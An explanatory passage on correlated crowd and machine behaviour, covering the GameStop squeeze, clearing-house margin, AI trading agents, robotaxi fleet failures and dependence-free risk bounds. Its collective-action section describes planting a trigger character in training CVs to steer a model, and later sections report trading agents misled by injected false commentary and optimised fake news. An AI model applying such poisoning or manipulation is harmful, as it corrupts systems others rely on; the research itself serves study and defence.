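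On 28 January the price reached $483, about 2,700% above its low on 8 January. The number of accounts trading GameStop rose from fewer than 10,000 a day at the start of the month to nearly 900,000 on 27 January, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. An average of 100 million shares traded each day in the second half of the month, about 15 times the 2020 average.

Melvin lost 53% in January, or about $4.5 billion by one estimate. The hedge fund Citadel and other investors put in nearly $3 billion to support it. On 28 January the trading app Robinhood and several other brokers stopped their customers from buying GameStop. The price closed 44% lower that day, and by 2 February it was down to $90.

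### What the SEC's staff found

In October 2021, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, reported that short sellers had bought heavily at times, particularly from 22 to 27 January, but that their purchases were a small fraction of all buying. The price also stayed high after the effect of those purchases should have faded. The staff concluded that "positive sentiment" had sustained the rise, but they could not tell whether buyers believed in the company or wanted to keep a squeeze going (Fortune, 2021).

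The staff found no evidence of a "gamma squeeze", in which heavy demand for call options can push up the share price, though many traders also believed in one. A call gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A dealer who sells calls usually buys some shares as protection and has to buy more as the price rises. In GameStop's case, individuals had mostly increased their buying of puts, which give the right to sell, and dealers were buying calls rather than selling them.

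*An Academic Critique of the SEC's GameStop Report* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), by six specialists in market structure, disputes both findings. The SEC staff's trading data began on 24 December, so they had to infer short positions from about three weeks of trades, as though nobody had been short before. Of the accounts that appeared to be short, they then counted purchases only by the half with the largest positions. The critics add that puts can also push a price up, because dealers who have sold puts hedge by shorting the share and buy shares back as the price rises.

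The critics' objections suggest that the SEC's staff underestimated forced buying, but nobody outside the agency has the data to say by how much. The objections do not explain why the price was still about 1,000% above its starting level seven months later, when few short sellers can still have been under pressure. Catheline (2022) offers a plausible explanation that fits both points: there was a small squeeze, but most of the rise came from people who bought because they expected one.

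### Committed minorities and consensus on Reddit

Lucchini and colleagues asked whether a small group had started the buying. They studied posts about GameStop from 27 November 2020 to 3 February 2021 and counted users as committed if they posted proof of their stake, such as a screenshot of their holding. They identified most of these posts from the forum's labels and found others with image-recognition software. There were 30,133 committed users, about 7% of everyone in the discussion.

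Posts showing commitment rose tenfold on 14 January and kept increasing for 11 days, although the price didn't rise again until the end of that period. The total number of posts, by contrast, followed the price. The early committed users were at the centre of the network of replies, and people at its edges joined them later. This fits the idea of a committed minority that draws in a crowd. But the tenfold rise came on the same day as the first price jump, so the evidence that commitment rose before the price did is good only for the second surge.

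*Self-induced consensus of Reddit users to characterise the GameStop short squeeze* (Mancini, Desiderio and colleagues, 2021) used a longer record of 22 million comments from September 2019 onwards. The researchers scored each comment's tone with software adapted to the forum's slang, and found that comments about GameStop became more positive from early December.

They then built a model of how a forum might suddenly agree. Each user either favours the plan (+1) or does not (−1), and *m* is the average opinion. A user normally copies a random contact, but with probability λ follows the mood of the whole forum, which favours the plan with probability:

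cᵐ / (1 + cᵐ)

Here c measures how engaged users are. In a large, well-mixed forum, the average opinion changes at the rate:

λ[(cᵐ − 1)/(cᵐ + 1) − m]

When m is close to zero, the fraction is approximately m ln(c)/2, so a slight majority grows only if ln(c) is greater than 2, or c is above about 7.4. At c = 7 the forum stays evenly split, at c = 10 about 80% of users end up with the same opinion, and at c = 20 about 93% do. A gradual rise in engagement can thus produce a sudden consensus, much as a small change in the spread of thresholds can turn Granovetter's minor disturbance into a riot.

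In this model, the forum could equally well agree to do nothing. Mancini and colleagues also say they cannot validate the model, because they would need private records of who bought shares. Desiderio, Aiello and colleagues (2024), in *The dynamics of the Reddit collective action*, later found that increases in discussion came before high trading volumes, which is better evidence that the forum mattered. None of the three studies can show what fraction of the buyers came from Reddit.

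### Coordination and common shocks

People who coordinate may choose a target because it is vulnerable, so an attack becomes more likely once they notice the weakness. GameStop's short interest was public, and Melvin had disclosed its bet in a regulatory filing. By contrast, a common shock such as a cold spell does not become more likely when a power grid is short of gas, and a planner can estimate its frequency from weather records.

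Suppose 900,000 people each pick one of 5,000 stocks at random and invest $1,000 in it. About 180 people, give or take 13, buy each stock, spending about $180,000. If they all choose GameStop, they spend $900 million on it, about three-quarters of the company's value at the start of January 2021. The total invested is the same in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of that total would not help anyone predict the concentrated buying.

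Robinhood's chief executive, Vladimir Tenev, told Congress that analysts had called the surge a five-standard-deviation event, with a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million (*Testimony of Vladimir Tenev*, 2021). If that is the chance on any one day, such an event should happen about once in 14,000 years of trading. The 1-in-3.5-million figure comes from a normal distribution, which doesn't account for people trying to cause the event.

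Most of the 900,000 accounts probably belonged to people who were not coordinating with anyone and bought because the price was rising. Most accounts joined late, the volume of posts followed the price, and some hedge funds bought too, according to Price's summary of the SEC report for Reuters. But momentum alone does not explain what started the rise, or why the crowd gathered around one of the most heavily shorted companies in the market. A fairly small group seems to have chosen the target, and a much larger one then supplied most of the money.

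The group also did not need a binding agreement. Each holder gained if others held on (strategic complementarity), although each could also profit by selling before the rest.

### The clearing house's margin call

In 2021, American share trades took two business days to complete, and the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) guaranteed them in the meantime. If a broker failed, the NSCC would complete its trades using margin, which is collateral the broker had already deposited. The guarantee therefore depended on a model, because the size of the deposit was based on an estimate of how far prices might move.

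The largest part of the margin was a Value-at-Risk charge on each broker's uncompleted trades. Bodson (2021), in *Written Testimony of Michael C. Bodson*, explains that the NSCC also added a "capital premium charge" if a broker's main margin requirement, R, was greater than its spare capital, C. The rules set this charge at:

(R/C) × (R − C)

A broker with $500 million of spare capital and a requirement of $600 million would owe an extra $120 million. If the requirement roughly doubled to $1.3 billion, the extra charge would be 17 times as large, at about $2.1 billion.

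Something close to this happened to Robinhood on 28 January, when the NSCC notified it at 5:11 in the morning that it needed about $3.7 billion on deposit. This included a Value-at-Risk charge of $1.3 billion and a capital premium charge of $2.2 billion. Robinhood had already deposited about $700 million, so it had to find another $3 billion by 10 o'clock. Staff of the House Financial Services Committee, who published their investigation in June 2022, found that the company had not included the premium charge in its forecasts. Most of the Value-at-Risk charge came from shares in the cinema chain AMC, which were also popular on Reddit, and only about $250 million came from GameStop.

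Robinhood's executives decided early that morning to stop purchases of the most volatile shares. Each purchase added to the uncompleted trades and so to later margin calls, while a sale could reduce them. Many customers suspected that Citadel had asked for the restriction, because its sister company handled many of Robinhood's orders. A Robinhood executive denied this under oath, according to The American Prospect, and the size of the margin call is enough to explain the restriction.

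At 9:11 the NSCC waived the premium charge for all six brokers that owed one, a total of $9.7 billion. It feared that several of them would default at once and endanger the whole market. Robinhood paid the remaining $734 million on time. The committee's staff concluded that Robinhood would have defaulted without the waiver.

The clearing system survived the squeeze. Every member met its revised margin call, even though the NSCC had just processed 474 million sides of trades in one day, over 100 million more than its previous record. *The Chairwoman's Staff Report on the January 2021 Meme Stock Event* (2022), by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, stresses this resilience. But the margin formula alone would have pushed at least one large broker into default. The system held because officials could set the charge aside and brokers could refuse orders, and neither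 step required them to predict the crowd's behaviour correctly. Robinhood's customers bore part of the cost, as their GameStop holdings fell from a peak of $2.6 billion before the restrictions to $1.2 billion the next day.

The total margin of $33.5 billion gave little sign of anything new, since it was only slightly above the peak in March 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the markets. But the March increase had been spread fairly evenly among brokers, while the January 2021 increase fell mainly on those that served individual investors.

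The waiver may also have weakened future guarantees, and *Games of hazard* criticises it as a bad precedent. Between January 2019 and mid-February 2021 the NSCC calculated the premium charge 307 times and reduced or cancelled it about 22% of the time, most often when markets were turbulent. The charge is meant to discourage brokers from taking on too much risk, but it deters them less if they expect a waiver in a crisis. Since May 2024 most American share trades have taken one business day to complete instead of two, which leaves less time for prices to move. Bodson expected such a change to cut Value-at-Risk charges by as much as 40%.

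### Algorithmic collective action

A small group can also steer a system that learns from data. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) developed a theory of how this works in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. For example, a recruitment platform might train software on people's CVs and job categories. Members of a collective add an unusual character to their CVs and all give the same category. They succeed if the software later assigns that category to any CV containing the character.

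Let α be the collective's share of the training data, and ξ the share of ordinary CVs that already contain the character. Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly those ordinary CVs point to a different category, and ε measures how far the software is from the best possible fit to its data. The success rate is then at least:

1 − ((1 − α)/α)Δξ − ε/(1 − ε)

Suppose Δ is 1 and the software fits its data perfectly, so ε is zero. The collective supplies 10,000 of a million CVs, and the character appears in one ordinary CV in 10,000. Only 99 ordinary CVs contain it, so the collective outnumbers them by about 100 to 1 and succeeds at least 99% of the time. If the character appeared in one ordinary CV in 100, 9,900 ordinary CVs would contain it, and the bound would guarantee a success rate of only 1%. A small group therefore has the most power over cases that are rare in ordinary data, and a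 platform's average accuracy reveals little about those cases.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory by training language models more than 2,000 times on CVs from a freelancing platform. Collectives with less than 1% of the CVs often succeeded. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner later studied fans who add a song to their playlists at carefully chosen positions. Fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as the average song that appeared equally often in that data. Both studies simulated the collectives and assumed that every member followed the plan.

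Real groups are less disciplined and may get in each other's way. In experiments by Karan and colleagues, a second collective cut the first one's effectiveness by as much as 75%. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how well their aims agree. A platform can also limit the influence of each person's data. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies one such method, differential privacy, which adds random noise during training and makes it harder for a collective to succeed. The paper also notes the older problem that people may leave the effort to others and still enjoy the benefit.

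### Meme stocks since 2021

When Keith Gill returned to social media in May 2024 after three years of silence, GameStop's shares rose 74% in a day. The company responded by selling 120 million new shares over the next few weeks, which raised about $3 billion and increased the supply of shares. A company whose shares are being squeezed can thus relieve the shortage itself, if it can issue new ones quickly enough.

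In June 2026 a Reddit post urging people to "Save Wendy's" helped start a rally in the hamburger chain's shares, which rose nearly 40% in two days, according to Baystreet.ca's *Wendy's Shares Rise Nearly 40% In Meme Stock Rally*. Ehsan (2026), in *Reddit Wants to 'Save Wendy's'*, points to familiar conditions, including a low share price and a short interest of 29%. That was high for 2026, but about a quarter of GameStop's level before the squeeze.

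A risk manager can look up these ingredients in advance, but many companies have them and most never attract a crowd. Even a famous name may not be enough to attract one. *GameStop (NYSE: GME) Stock Price Climbs* (Scott, 2026) reported that a rumour about Gill moved GameStop's price by only about 1% in September 2026.

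## Do AI agents make populations more or less predictable?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions for its user, such as booking a trip, trading shares or driving a car, and many agents run on a handful of models. People who hand their decisions to the same software may act together without knowing about one another, unlike GameStop's buyers, who first found one another on a forum. A single agent may be easier to predict than a person, but the total behaviour of a population of agents is predictable only if they don't all make the same mistake at once.

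### Agents in use

Personal agents have spread quickly. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, CNA, October 2026). OpenAI's rival agents, Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. OpenAI opened them on 2 December to subscribers who pay $20 a month (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, Fortune, December 2026). Meta's figure counts accounts, so it doesn't measure how many decisions people have handed over.

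Other AI agents trade or drive cars. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some language-model agents now place orders with real money. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was putting driverless cars into 15 American cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

### Seven models and 64 trading scenarios

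Ross and colleagues measured how alike language models are when they trade. They gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. They asked each model five times, averaged its answers, and split the resulting action into two parts:

action = λ × (fair value − price) + residual

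λ is the strength of the model's response to a wrong price. That response pushes the price towards fair value. The residual is everything else, such as a reaction to a trend or to an analyst's tone. Correlated residuals keep the variance above a minimum level, even in a large market.

The residual of a single model had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48 between models. With that correlation, the average of a million such traders would be as uncertain as the average of about two independent ones.

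Ross and colleagues compared all 21 pairs of models and found that more capable pairs had more strongly correlated residuals. This held for both measures of capability, a general test of knowledge and reasoning and a public ranking based on users' preferences. Whether the same company had made both models had no significant effect, so they conclude that using models from more companies does not address the main cause of the correlation.

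The data are too limited to support that conclusion. Seven models from four companies give only about three pairs with the same maker, so the test could easily have missed an effect. The 21 pairs are also not independent, because each model appears in six of them.

The correlation of 0.48 is based on averages of five answers. Averaging removes much of a model's random variation, so single decisions would be less alike. Part of the correlation may also be a sensible reaction to the same facts, and the experiment had no human traders for comparison. The most capable model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and companies have released stronger ones since, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues.

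Evidence from outside finance supports the same conclusion. Ross and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers. Models that made unrelated mistakes would agree on a wrong answer much less often, at least on questions with many possible answers.

### Sound and false information

In the simulated market described earlier, the models' similarity helped to correct prices when their information was sound. It helped more when the models traded more boldly. In markets made up of a single model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which responded most strongly to wrong prices, left an average error of about 1.33 on an asset worth between 90 and 120. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded most cautiously and left an average error of about 2.10, although it had the highest general scores of the three models tested.

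The fivefold to sevenfold rise in errors under false commentary came from orders that moved the price away from fair value. Every order the models placed under neutral commentary moved the price towards fair value, but under false commentary only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42% of Sonnet's did.

This was a severe test because all the language models in a given market were copies of one model, and in every round they read eight comments that contained the same false claim and an instruction to trade on a lower estimate. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only a few times, and they did not test their formula's prediction that the errors persist as the number of traders grows.

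Less extreme manipulation has a smaller effect. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which software wrote fake financial news and refined it based on how a trading agent reacted. About 27% of the fake items changed a trade. That may be tolerable for one investor, but if thousands of agents read the same feed, the items that work will probably fool many of them at once.

### Do models copy one another?

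Language models seem to imitate other traders less than people do. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated a 2009 experiment, replacing its 32 financial professionals with four language models. In the basic version, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the current price and all earlier trades, and then buys, sells or does nothing. A trader who ignores the signal and follows the majority is herding.

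Across the versions of the experiment, the models followed their private signals in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. When the models ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could therefore lead to fewer price bubbles.

The models differed widely around this average. Hansen and Lee (2026) give results for each model in conference slides on the same research. In the version where the average was 61%, Llama 3 followed its signals 98% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro did so only 37–38% of the time, less often than the professionals. These two mostly traded on one of the two possible signals and did nothing on the other, and they did not copy anyone.

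Some of the models' independence was a mistake. In one round the price was 62, after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that a bad signal left a 30% chance of the asset being worth 100, so the expected value was 30 and it should sell. But the earlier purchases were evidence that other traders had received good signals. Given that evidence, the expected value was 83 even after a bad signal, so the best choice was to buy whatever the signal.

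Hansen and Lee then gave the models guidance on maximising profit. The models made the same trade regardless of their signal in 59% of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.80 to 14.95 in the experiment's currency. A trading firm would have good reason to give its agents similar guidance, so the low rate of herding may not hold in commercial use.

### How agents can act alike without copying

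Agents can imitate one another less and still behave in more correlated ways, because they can respond in the same way to the same information. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, each trader gets a separate signal, so traders who follow their signals make separate mistakes. Outside the laboratory, thousands of agents may read the same report and make the same mistake.

Suppose 1,000 agents each trade on a signal that is wrong 30% of the time. If the signals are independent, about 300 agents trade the wrong way, with a standard deviation of about 14. If they all read the same report instead, all 1,000 trade the wrong way 30% of the time. The average is 300 in both cases, and no agent copies another.

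Hansen and Lee deliberately leave the effect of many traders using the same model to other researchers. In their slides, they do suggest that relying on private information could make markets less correlated, but this requires the information to actually be private and the models to interpret it differently.

The models in the experiment also shared a quirk. When the researchers labelled good signals green and bad ones red, the models followed them 98.5% of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, that fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models sold on good news or bought on bad. Red means a rising price on Chinese stock screens, so agents with this bias could all misread such a screen without herding.

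### A shared model as a common exposure

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a related result for a fleet of agents built on one model. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, and show that sharing a model keeps it above a certain minimum however large the fleet grows. Lee also co-wrote the herding study.

For example, suppose that on 1% of days a fault in the shared model makes each agent fail with probability 50%, and that on other days each agent fails with probability 0.1%. On the worst 1% of days, an average of at least half the fleet fails, whether it has ten agents or ten million, because those days are on average at least as bad as the faulty ones. If each agent had its own model, with faults on unrelated days, about 0.6% of a very large fleet would fail each day, and the worst days would be only slightly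 worse.

Agents that respond to one another can add to the danger. If they defer to each other more under stress, their actions become correlated even without a fault in the shared model. A widely used model is also an attractive target, because an attacker who finds one weakness can use it against every agent that runs on the model.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the floor, and that regulators need to limit dependence on any single model in advance. But the numbers in their monograph are illustrative, and they call fitting the theory to real data the central open problem. They prove that the floor exists, but not whether a realistic figure is half of a fleet or one agent in 100,000.

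### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before going. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker gives the car guidance but does not drive it.

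Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so they could usually handle the task. But too many of them requested help at the same time. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

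The fleet made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, some of them because of ordinary congestion. Over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. (SFCTA, the county transport authority, gives a figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars.)

When cars share a limited pool of remote workers, more frequent requests for help can leave much of the fleet stopped. Suppose 800 cars share 70 workers, and each request takes one minute. If every car asks for help about once an hour, at unrelated times, about 13 workers are busy at any moment. If a blackout makes each car need help again after five minutes of driving, the workers can still answer only 70 requests a minute. Each car then waits more than five minutes for an answer, and over half the fleet is stopped at any moment.

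These rates are illustrative, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. That might be plenty on a normal day, when the cars' problems are mostly unrelated.

Waymo's emergency telephone line was also overloaded. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 31 calls to the line from the city's emergency dispatchers. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on it, mostly on hold. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency accepts that the effect of the cars is difficult to separate from that of the power cut.

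Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

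Like the data centres in Virginia, the cars all followed the same cautious rule, and the same event triggered it. Stopping to ask is sensible for one car, and a test of one car in a blackout would probably have gone well because a remote worker would have answered immediately. A safety case for the fleet would have needed to model the queue of requests to remote workers.

### Fleet failures in 2026

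At least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, trapping some passengers for up to two hours (Reuters, 2026). China later suspended new permits for driverless cars nationwide (Gioino, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that nobody was hurt and that police suspected a system failure. If the police were right, the common shock came from inside the fleet's system, so records of the city's weather or power supply would not have helped to predict it.

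In another San Francisco incident, on 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Some ran out of power while idling and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A human driver's car can also run out of charge in a jam, but sending dozens of similar cars to one event increases the chance that several will do so together.

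Robotaxi recalls show how many vehicles a single flaw can affect. In June, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because they could drive past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It was the company's second recall in two months, after one for driving through flooded roads (InsideEVs, *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*). Human drivers also enter flooded roads, but they don't share software that can give thousands of them the same flaw.

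### Testing, logging and updating agents

Mistakes are also easier to correct in a fleet with shared software than among human drivers, because the company can update every car. After the power cut, Waymo gave its cars information about regional blackouts so that they would ask for help less often, and set up an alert for sudden increases in requests. Waymo reports that its rate of crashes causing serious injury or death in San Francisco is 88% below that of human drivers. But a fleet can be much safer than people on an average day and still fail in a way that independent drivers would be very unlikely to.

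Researchers can also test agents far more cheaply than people. Hansen and Lee reran their experiment with different signal colours, rewards and lengths, which would have been too expensive with financial professionals. Before releasing an agent, a company could put a million copies of it through a simulated bank run, which regulators cannot do with real depositors.

Tests on historical data are less reliable than they seem, because a model's training data may include accounts of the events. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which the risk-adjusted returns of language-model trading agents fell by 51–62% when the test covered dates after their training data ended. An agent that trades steadily in a replay of March 2020 may do so because its training data showed that prices recovered. A successful test may also stop being valid, since the company that supplies a model can change it without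 the user's knowledge.

Logs could show the cause of a failure more directly than interviews with people can, but they are often incomplete. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. In one test on failed tasks involving several agents, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time, but the decisive step only 14.2%. Better record-keeping could fix part of this. In April 2026 American bank regulators replaced their guidance on managing model risk, but the new guidance does not cover AI agents.

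AI agents probably make populations more predictable on ordinary days, because developers can measure the agents' behaviour repeatedly and correct it. They can make unusual days worse, because conditions that nobody tested may cause the same error everywhere. Using several models reduces this risk if their faults differ, but gives little protection when they all rely on the same false report or the same help desk.

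A faulty update is another common shock if every agent receives it at once. A company can send an update to 1% of its cars first and watch for problems. This would catch a fault that appears in normal traffic within a few days, but to catch one that appears only in a blackout, the company would also have to simulate a blackout with the whole fleet on the road and a realistic number of people answering the cars' requests.

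## What can be guaranteed without assuming independence?

Neither copies of one AI model nor depositors who read the same news make mistakes independently. A planner can still limit the risk from their combined behaviour, but the guarantee gets weaker as the planner assumes less about how their actions are linked.

### Bounds for 10,000 people

Suppose again that each of 10,000 people acts on a given day with probability 0.1, so that 1,000 act on average, and that a service has room for just under 2,000. If people act independently, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of 2,000 or more acting is at most e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷.

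Now suppose the planner can defend only a weaker claim, that the correlation ρ between any two people is at most 0.01. Cantelli's inequality needs only the variance V of the total S:

P(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ V / (V + t²)

Here the variance V is at most about 90,900 and t is 1,000, so the chance is at most 8.3%. On a day with 2,000 people, the squared distance from the mean is a million, so if more than 8.3% of days were like that, the variance would exceed that limit.

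No better bound is possible from that information. Suppose that on 8.3% of days exactly 2,000 randomly chosen people act, and on other days about 909 do. Each person still acts on a tenth of days, and ρ is 0.01.

If the planner knows nothing about dependence, the best upper bound on the chance that at least 2,000 people act on a given day is 50%. A higher chance would push the daily average above 1,000 even if nobody acted on the other days. The chance is exactly 50% if a fair coin flip each morning determines whether nobody acts or 2,000 randomly chosen people do. Each person then acts with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, as required.

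Ruling out correlation between pairs is much weaker than assuming full independence. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) derives the best possible bound when every pair of people is independent but larger groups may not be. In this example, the bound is 0.09%, or about one day in three years. A planner who checked all 50 million pairs and found no correlation could still face a day when twice the usual number of people act.

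| What the planner assumes | Highest chance that 2,000 or more act | Capacity that keeps the chance of overload below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts independently | e⁻²⁰⁰ | about 1,150 |
| Every pair is independent | 0.09% | about 1,300 |
| ρ is at most 0.01 | 8.3% | about 4,000 |
| Nothing about dependence | 50% | 10,000 |

A larger population helps only under the stronger assumptions. With a million people and ρ of at most 0.01, the chance that a fifth of them act can still be 8.3%.

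### Worst-case Value-at-Risk

Banks often know more about each of their losses separately than about how the losses combine. They can then ask how high Value-at-Risk (VaR) could be under any form of dependence, and it can be higher than under perfect correlation. Suppose two trading desks each lose between £10 million and £20 million on their worst 1% of days, with every amount in that range equally likely. Each has a 99% VaR of £10 million. If their losses always rise and fall together, the combined VaR is £20 million.

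But suppose the desks have their bad days together, and one loses £20 million when the other loses £10 million, £19 million when the other loses £11 million, and so on. They then lose £30 million together on every bad day, so the combined VaR is £30 million.

Finding the worst case is much harder with three or more losses. *Extremal Dependence Concepts* (2015) explains that the solution for two does not extend directly, and credits Paul Embrechts, Giovanni Puccetti and Ludger Rüschendorf with a general numerical method, the rearrangement algorithm. The algorithm lists each desk's worst losses in a column, so that each row is one possible bad day. It then reorders one column so that its largest losses fall in the rows where the other desks lose least in total, and repeats this column by column until the row totals are as even as it can make them. The smallest row total approximates the worst-case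 VaR.

A limit on the variance of the combined loss reduces this worst case. Bernard and McLeish (2015) note in *Algorithms for Finding Copulas Minimizing Convex Functions of Sums* that, under such a limit, the worst total takes just two values. The total in the example also takes two values, 2,000 people on some days and 909 on the rest.

The bank has to justify the loss distribution for each desk, including the rare large losses. Being cautious also means holding £30 million of capital instead of £20 million in the example, to cover a pattern of losses that may never occur.

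### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation chooses an action that works acceptably under every probability distribution in a set, called the ambiguity set. If x is the action, ξ the uncertain outcome and 𝒰 the set of allowed distributions, the planner solves:

minimise over x: the largest value of E_P[cost(x, ξ)] for any P in 𝒰

The capacities in the table come from a simple version of this problem. For each row, the planner allows a different set of distributions and finds the smallest capacity that meets the 1% limit under all of them.

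Another common ambiguity set contains every distribution close to the historical record. Suppose past totals were all very near 1,000, and the planner allows any distribution that can be made by changing those totals by an average of at most 10 people a day. Raising one day's total to 2,000 changes it by about 1,000, so at most about 1% of days can reach that level. If the planner allows an average change of 50, the limit rises to 5%.

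Planners can use statistical theory to estimate how large the set should be if the record is a random sample from conditions that will continue. They can't use it to predict how far behaviour will move once a new AI system is in use, so someone has to justify the size of the set on other grounds. A larger set means paying for more spare capacity.

### Bounded behaviour without probabilities

The traffic-light proof described earlier uses only a set of possible arrivals, with no distribution. Coogan and colleagues let that set consist of several boxes, each with its own range for every entry road, so designers can describe dependence between roads without probabilities. Suppose two roads can each bring up to 20 cars in one time step, but they can't both bring more than 5 in the same step. Two boxes cover every allowed case, and at most 25 cars can arrive together, compared with 40 without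 the restriction.

The traffic authority has to show that both roads can't be busy at once, perhaps because one signal controls both. If the authority is wrong about this, the proof gives no protection. Wider boxes are safer, but the designer can prove fewer requirements with them, and using more boxes takes longer to compute.

### Are worst-case bounds too loose to use?

Few organisations would build for all 10,000 people when 1,000 usually come, which is a fair objection to assuming nothing. But planners usually have some knowledge, and even a modest amount can make a bound much tighter.

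It helps to know who usually acts. Suppose 900 of the 10,000 people act every day, and an average of 100 of the other 9,100 do. The expected total is still 1,000. But for 2,000 people to act, at least 1,100 of the occasional users must act, and the chance of that is at most 100/1,100, or about 9%, however people's actions depend on one another. Ramachandra and Natarajan credit the general form of this bound to a 1978 result by Rüger.

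Knowing which groups are independent of one another can help even more. Suppose the 10,000 people live in 1,000 households of ten. Members of a household may influence one another in any way, but the households are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to household totals, bounds the chance at e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion. Cantelli's inequality, using only the largest variance such households could produce, bounds it at 0.9%. These low bounds depend almost entirely on the households' independence, so the planner needs good evidence for it.

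Partial knowledge helps much less against a common shock. Suppose people act independently except on days with alarming news, when anything could happen. Then the chance that 2,000 act is at most the chance of such a day plus a negligible amount. To show with 95% confidence that these days are rarer than 1 in 20,000, a planner relying on records alone would need about 60,000 days without one, or 164 years. Better mathematics can't make up for missing records, so the planner needs either another source of evidence or a system that can withstand the shock.

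### Random delays for car chargers

British regulations passed in 2021 create some independence between electric-car chargers. Many owners set their chargers to start when electricity becomes cheaper, so a large number could switch on in the same second. The rules require home chargers to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before starting or changing their rate of charge.

If a million cars are due to start charging at midnight, at 7 kilowatts each, demand will jump by 7 gigawatts at once. If each charger instead waits a random time of up to ten minutes, about 1,670 cars start each second, give or take 41, and demand rises by about 12 megawatts a second. The independence comes from random numbers in the chargers, so it doesn't depend on a theory of what car owners will do. The delay prevents the sudden jump, but demand still reaches 7 gigawatts after ten minutes, and generators have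 to meet that full load.

Owners can override the delay to charge immediately. The UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), a consultation on new rules, explains that some companies had taken this to mean they could let owners turn the delay off permanently. If a fifth of the million owners did so, 1.4 gigawatts of demand would still arrive at once. The draft rules would limit each override to one charging session and extend random delays to heat pumps and home batteries.

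The delay also doesn't apply when a device is following instructions from a load controller, a company that manages many customers' appliances remotely. A single mistaken instruction could switch on many devices at once. The UK government plans to address this through licence conditions for load controllers. It also proposes good-practice advice on how devices should behave after a power cut or communications failure, but that advice would not be binding at first.

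### Trading halts

A market-wide trading halt, or circuit breaker, stops share trading after a large fall in prices. It gives investors time to find out why others are selling, though it doesn't make them independent. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare bank runs with the downward price spirals that halts are meant to contain.

American exchanges adopted halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall before then stops it for another 15. A 20% fall at any time closes the market for the day. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

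In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges and several trading firms concluded that the halts on those four days had calmed the market without causing harm. Quoted prices became less volatile after trading resumed, and every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. Research by WFE, the exchanges' trade association, also found that selling pressure eased afterwards.

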